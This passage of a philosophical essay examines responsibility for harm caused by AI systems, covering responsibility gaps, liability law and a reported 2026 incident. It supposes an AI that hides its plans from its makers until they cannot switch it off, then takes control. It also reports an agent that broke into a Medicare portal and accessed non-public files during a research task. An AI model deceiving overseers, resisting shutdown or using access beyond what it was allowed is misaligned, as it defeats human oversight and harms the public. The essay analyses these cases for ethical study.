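Competition partly excuses a manager who would go bankrupt if he alone stopped, but it does not excuse him for lobbying against a rule that would also bind his rivals, since that rule would remove the pressure he complains of.

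### Systems with aims of their own

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies the gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. "Unintentional" covers both harm that people expect and harm they don't, although the difference matters for blame. The table below separates the two. It also gives AI systems their own row, because a system that pursued its own goals against its makers' wishes would not fit among human causes or natural ones such as earthquakes.

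| Who or what acts | Intended | Foreseen but not aimed at | Unforeseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using or building AI | Criminals or states using AI as a weapon | Freight companies that know the figures; gradual disempowerment, now that researchers have described it | Flash crash of 2010; the cycle of predicted arrests, at first |
| An AI system with aims of its own | Seizing power from people | Using up farmland or water that people need | Side effects the system did not predict |

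Some cases change category or fit more than one. The production web begins as an unforeseen harm and becomes a foreseen one when people realise what the companies are doing. In the missile submarine example, the government that strikes first intends the attack, but the developers of the AI that frightened it may not have expected a war. Uber's engineers did not foresee the death of a particular woman, but they knew they had switched off a safeguard.

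Dupuy's description fits the lower row worst. Suppose an AI system hides its plans from its makers, waits until they cannot switch it off, and then takes control. This catastrophe would have an intending agent in a fairly ordinary sense, because the system would have chosen the outcome and worked towards it. If we called it a catastrophe without an author, we would be considering only the human beings.

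Something can have intentions without being a moral agent. A fox intends to kill the hens, but only the farmer who left the henhouse open has done wrong. If Grinbaum is right that machines do not understand good and evil, an AI takeover would be a moral evil only if the AI's makers had been careless or worse. Future systems that do understand good and evil may share the guilt.

The two rows may also be hard to separate in practice. The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe can begin without a hostile machine, but they expect people to hand over more and more decisions, and suggest that some AI systems may effectively own themselves. A system that gained power this way might later use it for its own ends. People would then have given up control unintentionally, but the system would have chosen how to use it.

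## Responsibility gaps: who answers for harm done by AI systems

A freight manager who knows what his automation will cost other companies can answer for it. It is harder to say who should answer when a machine does something nobody told it to do or expected. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). A responsibility gap occurs when someone seems to be needed to answer for a harm, but nobody meets the conditions for being responsible.

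### Matthias's argument from control

Matthias starts with ordinary objects. If someone burns his house down with a candle, we hold him responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, we hold the manufacturer responsible. But if a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle across Mars in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole, we hold nobody responsible and society bears the loss.

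His argument about machines that learn has three premises, the last of which he mostly takes for granted:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between different courses of action.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules it follows, so neither its makers nor its operators can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
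3. The machine cannot be responsible in their place.

Matthias concludes that nobody is responsible for some of the things such machines do. In one of his examples, a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. In another, a robot dog discovers that it can save its battery by galloping, and injures a child. Both machines learn by trial and error, so their makers cannot remove every error without also preventing the learning. Matthias thinks we will not give such machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

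Matthias considers the reply that a manufacturer can at least predict how often its lifts will fail, and dismisses it in a footnote because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. But hardly anyone who does something risky has such a guarantee. A bus company cannot know which of its drivers will crash, yet if it makes them drive for twenty hours without sleep, we blame it for the crash that follows. The first premise is plausible if it requires people to foresee the kind of harm they may cause, and much less plausible if it requires them to foresee the particular event. The second premise shows only that the makers of learning machines cannot foresee the particular event. If, as Matthias claims, these machines will make mistakes, their makers have reason to expect harm of some kind.

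He also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the article, which makes it seem that when nobody deserves blame, nobody has to pay for the harm either.

### Sparrow's weapons and the four gaps

In 2007 the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets. The officer who sent it did not choose this target. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought a just war requires someone we can hold responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

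Officers already command soldiers, who are also unpredictable. International law holds commanders responsible for their troops' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. An officer who launches a weapon despite the programmers' warning is in a similar position. Sparrow can answer that when a careful officer's troops commit a crime, we can still blame the soldiers, but if a careful officer's machine does harm, there is nobody to blame. This difference is real, but it arises only when everyone involved has been careful.

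"Responsible" has several meanings in these arguments. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four gaps, each of which can occur without the others.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | A road crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the reasons for an action | A doctor who cannot tell a patient why the software suggested a diagnosis |
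| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to citizens | A government agency that relies on a private company's AI |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and willing to do it | Engineers who consider only the technical benefits of a system |

The culpability gap is about blame, and the two accountability gaps are about answerability. Liability has no row of its own because Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss compensation under culpability. This is unfortunate, since a company can pay for a harm even if nobody there deserves blame.

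They also deny that learning machines created the problem. Bureaucracies produced similar gaps long before, because it is hard to hold any individual responsible for what many people did together. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. AI increases the number of people involved. A self-driving car may depend on a driver, a manufacturer, two software companies, a standards agency and data from thousands of other drivers, and each party can blame the others.

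### The case against responsibility gaps

Daniel Tigard makes the shortest objection, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. As Danaher summarises it in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, if we can trace the harm to a human being, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not an appropriate target for blame either, nobody ought to answer for the harm, and it is a mistake to demand that someone should. This argument will not satisfy a victim, who may want an explanation or compensation even if nobody deserves blame.

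Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks when such gaps are supposed to occur. He imagines an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle whose behaviour she cannot predict and sends it out without trying to reduce the risks. It injures bystanders. She could not control the vehicle, but she is plainly to blame because she was careless. So a gap can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. People who believe in gaps must then describe a case in which a machine's autonomy excuses someone we would have blamed if an ordinary machine had done the same damage, and Königs doubts that they have.

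Suppose a company tests a delivery robot for a year, has people watch it, and fixes every fault they find, and then the robot does something entirely new and breaks a pedestrian's leg. Nobody deserves blame. The company is excused by the care it took rather than by the robot's autonomy, since we would also excuse the maker of an ordinary van who had been equally careful. By the Stanford Encyclopedia's definition, the broken leg is a natural evil, like the death of a child who runs out in front of a careful driver. If responsibility gaps consist of cases like this, they existed long before computers.

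Other philosophers address the gap by appealing to the duties that come with a role. Sven Nyholm compares people who use autonomous machines to managers, who can be responsible for what their subordinates do without controlling every movement. Owners of trained animals are a similar case. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied to Sparrow in 2016 that the main question about a weapon is whether it distributes risk fairly, and that the public has a responsibility to regulate its design. On that view, a regulator decides how often a machine may fail, and people who meet that standard have done their duty.

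The critics are largely right, but carefulness is harder to judge than they suggest. Courts know what to expect of a careful driver because they have more than a century of car accidents to draw on. Nobody has comparable experience with a new kind of AI system, so a company can often argue that its tests were as good as anyone's. Autonomy may therefore excuse people in practice, even if it shouldn't. Matthias now talks more about power than prediction. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

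### Danaher on gaps worth having

John Danaher, a philosopher at the University of Galway, thinks we should welcome some responsibility gaps. His argument starts from tragic choices, in which any decision leaves a serious moral claim unmet. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients, aged fifty and eighty, will fail one of them whatever she does. According to Danaher, people cope with such choices by persuading themselves that the choice was not really tragic, by handing it to someone else, or by making it themselves and living with the guilt. Handing the choice to another person normally moves the guilt to them, while handing it to a machine might relieve everyone, but only if we do not then insist on finding a human to blame.

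This is humane in one respect, since a doctor who did nothing wrong gains little from years of remorse, which may also harm her next patients. But someone has to decide what the machine will favour, such as the number of years a patient is likely to live, and the eighty-year-old's family can reasonably ask that person to defend the choice. Grinbaum's proposal that machines should draw lots has the same problem. Danaher partly acknowledges it, granting that some designs make tragic choices harder. Engineers who program a car's response to an unavoidable crash must choose months in advance whom to endanger, which a driver with half a second to react never has to do.

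His argument works better for blame than for answerability. We can decide not to blame the doctor or the programmer and still require the hospital to publish and explain the rule.

### Three votes on releasing a model

A committee can make the problem of many hands worse by reaching a decision that most of its members reject. Suppose an AI company releases a model only if a committee of three finds, in separate votes, that the model is safe and that the company monitors it well enough.

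| Member | Is the model safe? | Is it monitored well enough? | Should the company release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Clara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Both conditions pass by two votes to one, so the company releases the model, though only Anna thinks it should. Theorists call this a discursive dilemma. If the model then causes harm, Ben and Clara can say they were against releasing it, and Anna can say she gave her honest opinion and had only one vote. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that a group can be responsible as an agent in its own right, even when its members are not fully responsible.

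Anna, Ben and Clara may still be responsible in this example. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, who examined what they call responsibility voids, hold a person responsible for an outcome if the person acted as an agent, the action contributed to the outcome, and the person had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute. All three members contributed. Each condition needed two votes and received exactly two, so Ben could have stopped the release by voting that the model was unsafe.

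To conclude that nobody is responsible, we therefore need a further assumption about the members' alternatives. One option is to assume that members must vote honestly. Ben thought the model was safe, so he could have used his vote to block the release only by lying, which may be unreasonable to ask of him. The other is to assume that the members could not tell how the others would vote. They may then have had no reason to think that a different vote would make the release less likely.

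Even with these additions, Anna is to blame if she approved the monitoring without looking at it. Ben and Clara could have asked for a final vote on the release and would have won it. Somebody also chose the rule that the committee would vote on each condition separately.

Braham and van Hees also proved that if a procedure of this general kind never leaves such a void, and never makes different people responsible for different aspects of the outcome, it must be a dictatorship, in which one member decides everything (reported in Jiang and Naumov, 2025, *Higher-Order Responsibility*). A company may reasonably prefer a committee and accept that Ben answers for the judgement about safety and Clara for the judgement about monitoring.

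### What the formal results prove

Jiang and Naumov's own test is stricter. Under it, a person is responsible for a bad outcome only if he could have prevented it whatever anyone else did. In their example, 15 kilograms of waste will kill the fish in a river, and two factories have 20 kilograms each. The first factory dumps its waste and the fish die. It could not have guaranteed their survival, because the second factory might have dumped its own waste. The second could not have saved them, because the first had already dumped enough to kill them. So neither factory is responsible under this test.

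But the first factory is responsible for the gap. Had it held back, the second factory alone would have determined whether the fish survived, and would have been responsible if it killed them. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. They prove that when agents each act once, in a fixed order, knowing what the earlier ones did, at least one of them is always responsible at some order no higher than the number of agents.

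This is less reassuring than it sounds, because it concerns power and ignores fault. Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara vote openly in that order. By Clara's turn, Anna and Ben have both voted that the model is safe but have split on whether the monitoring is good. Only Clara can now guarantee that the company won't release the model, and to do so she must vote against the monitoring. She thinks the monitoring is good, so she votes for it. On Jiang and Naumov's test she is the only one responsible, though she opposed the release and Anna wanted it.

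Under this test, people who ought to answer for harm can also escape responsibility. In a second paper, *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), Jiang and Naumov discuss American states where a condemned prisoner escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor support him. If the board refuses, an innocent prisoner dies and neither party counts as responsible, since neither could have saved him alone. They prove that checking whether a procedure has such gaps is, in general, at least as hard as problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. Anyone can check a committee of three by listing the possible votes, but a system of hundreds of interacting agents may be too large to check.

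Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, go further and offer a theorem that accountability becomes impossible once AI agents are autonomous enough. They give each agent a share of responsibility for an outcome and impose four rules:

- Only agents whose actions affect the outcome can have a share.
- No agent's share can be larger than the probability with which it could predict the outcome.
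- At least one agent must have a share that is not trivial.
- The shares must add up to 1.

They then consider a loop in which people and AI agents keep reacting to one another, and an outcome that only members of the loop affect. They score each AI agent's autonomy by multiplying how often it acts without human approval by how independent its beliefs are of its supervisor's. They argue that if the least autonomous AI agent scores *a*, nobody in the loop can predict the outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*. In a loop of *n* agents, the shares of responsibility can therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*), which is less than 1 whenever *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. With three agents and a score of 0.8, each can have a share of at most 0.2, so at least 0.4 of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

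The arithmetic is correct, but the rules are hard to accept. If a man points a six-chamber revolver holding one bullet at a stranger and pulls the trigger, he can predict the death with a probability of only one in six. Yet if the stranger dies, the man is responsible for the whole death, not a sixth of it. The last rule treats responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided, but two people who beat a third to death may each be fully responsible, and courts often make each of several wrongdoers liable for the entire loss.

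The outlined proof also concludes too quickly that an agent who knows little about the others can't predict the outcome with confidence. Someone who knows nothing about a particular flight can still be almost certain that it will land safely. The theorem also assumes that only members of the loop can affect the outcome, so it leaves out the company that built the loop and switched it on. Tibebu and Shemtaga confirmed their predictions on 3,000 artificial groups, but these groups follow the same assumptions. Their advice to share accountability among several parties is sensible even without the theorem.

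### The Medicare breach of 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent was working on a health research task. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor and the incident unacceptable. The incident is useful for testing the theories because it really happened, although it was not a catastrophe.

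Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the breach. The company called it unintentional, and health research is a harmless purpose. The agent may have aimed at the files the way a fox aims at hens, as a step towards finishing its task.

Probably nobody foresaw that an agent would enter this particular portal. But Matthias had warned in 2004 that software agents work out of their makers' sight, and that a maker might learn of a fault only much later. By 2026 a leading AI company could hardly claim that it was unaware of the danger.

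OpenAI had built the agent and could decide what it had access to and who monitored it. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, controlled the portal's defences, which failed. That may be a fault too, but weak defences don't excuse a break-in. On Matthias's view, OpenAI may lack the control that blame requires, because it could not predict what the agent would do. Königs would ask whether the company had taken enough care before running the agent, which is the better question. Under Jiang and Naumov's test, OpenAI very easily counts as responsible, because it could have guaranteed that its agent did no harm by not running it, just as any driver could guarantee not causing a crash by not driving.

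The delay in reporting the breach is easier to judge than the breach itself. Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). If the company knew about the breach for most of those months, people there either chose not to report it or neglected to, and if it did not know, its monitoring was poor. The agent's unpredictability is no excuse in either case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts also showed delays in Canberra.

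OpenAI eventually answered for the breach in the sense that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of the Australian parliament and described new safeguards, as White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* (2026). An apology and an explanation provide answerability, but they do not settle blame or liability. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports calls for prosecution. But the main Australian offence of unauthorised access to data requires that someone intend the access and know it is unauthorised, so it is hard to apply to a company that was only careless.

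On 10 November the Australian government accepted all eighteen recommendations of a rapid review. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), these include considering mandatory reporting of AI incidents within a fixed time, and options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Australia already has one for foreign bribery, under which a company is guilty if someone working for it pays a bribe for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. A similar offence for AI would let a court convict a careless company without finding that anyone intended the harm.

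But the government did not publish the review's findings, so Australians learned what it might do next without a full explanation of what had gone wrong. Officials rather than a machine created this gap in public accountability.

### Young's forward-looking responsibility

The American political theorist Iris Marion Young offered a way to assign responsibility without blame. In *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death, she describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat, cannot find another near her work, and cannot afford the deposit on one she finds elsewhere. Her landlord and the letting agents treat her decently. She faces homelessness because thousands of people are acting legally and for ordinary reasons in the same housing market.

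Young thought it useless to look for a culprit in such a case. She argued that everyone who takes part in the process shares a responsibility to work with others to change it. How much each person should do depends on their power, how much they benefit, their interest in change and their ability to organise. Her approach suits structural risks from AI, where punishing one company may change little. Under it, developers and governments would have to do the most, and the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues also asked the most of these two groups.

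The philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised a strong objection in her foreword to the book. If someone has a duty to act and does nothing, she has failed in that duty once the time for acting has passed, and we may blame her. Young wanted to keep people looking ahead, but a responsibility that never turns into blame is easy to ignore. Young's approach also doesn't help a person whom an AI system has already injured and who needs someone to pay the medical bills.

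### Strict liability and the new European rules

Under strict liability, someone must pay for a harm even if they were not at fault. Many legal systems apply it to keepers of dangerous animals, who must pay for a mauling even if the cage was secure. Because this liability does not depend on blame, victims can receive compensation even where Matthias finds nobody responsible.

Strict liability can also make companies more careful. Suppose an AI agent causes €3 million of damage a year, and better monitoring, costing €1 million, would reduce the damage to €1 million. A company that must pay for all the damage will buy the monitoring, because its total cost falls from €3 million to €2 million. If the company is liable only for negligence, victims have to prove that it should have bought the monitoring, which is difficult when the technology is new.

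New product liability rules apply in the European Union from 9 December 2026. They treat software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempt free and open-source software that is not supplied as part of a business. A victim must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, courts can presume it when the victim shows that it is likely.

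The rules deal directly with machines that learn. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The child injured by Matthias's robot dog would therefore have a good claim. The executive in the lift would get nothing, because the rules cover death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses such as a missed deal. They would not have helped much with the Medicare breach either, even if it had happened in Europe, because they cover destroyed or corrupted data but not a loss of confidentiality.

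A second European law would have covered more kinds of harm. The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 to help victims who sue for negligence, for instance after an AI system has discriminated against them. If a victim proved that a company had broken certain duties of care, a court could have presumed that this breach caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Such victims must now rely on each country's rules of evidence.

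Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against expecting liability law to solve everything. A large company can treat compensation as a running cost and never explain itself, and its engineers may feel no more responsible than before. That is a good reason to require companies to explain themselves as well as compensate victims.

### Legal personhood for AI

Strict liability needs a human being or a company to pay. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI system that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, the victims have nobody to sue. Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, suggest making such a system a legal person with limited duties, without claiming that it would be conscious. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities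 that a society can assign separately as it finds useful, so an AI might be able to sign contracts and face sanctions but not vote.

Their model is maritime law. Shipowners are often far away or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay for the damage. A court could similarly seize an AI's money or stop its software.

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, interpret the same law differently. They argue that a case against a ship or a cask of wine gives the object no legal standing and is only a way to reach absent or unknown owners. If they are right, courts could seize an ownerless AI's money without making it a person. They think treating AI systems as objects may still muddle the law once people want to marry their companion robots or leave them money. They also distinguish companies, which the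 law creates, from human beings, whom the law only recognises as persons, and complain that writers on AI often confuse the two.

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, and more than 150 experts signed an open letter against it. Joanna Bryson and two legal scholars argued in 2017 that people could use electronic persons to escape their own liability. A company might place a dangerous agent in a separate legal entity with €10,000 in the bank, leaving victims to sue that entity instead of the company. Lawmakers could require the entity to hold more money or buy insurance, but they would then be regulating the company behind it, which they could have done from the start.

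Personhood therefore seems useful mainly for systems that have no owner, which are currently rare or non-existent. It also provides only a party to pay compensation. A system that does not understand what it did cannot feel guilt, and punishing it would mean little to its victims.

### Unpredictable machines and unimaginable scale

Matthias and Dupuy both describe harm that nobody seems to answer for, but they start from different places. Matthias starts from machines whose behavior nobody can predict. His examples are small and easy to imagine, such as a child with a bruised leg or an executive stuck on the 34th floor. If engineers learned to predict what such machines would do, the responsibility gap he describes would close.

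Dupuy starts from people who mean well but can no longer imagine all that they have the power to do. Better predictions of what machines will do would not reassure him, because engines and power stations warm the climate even though they are entirely predictable.
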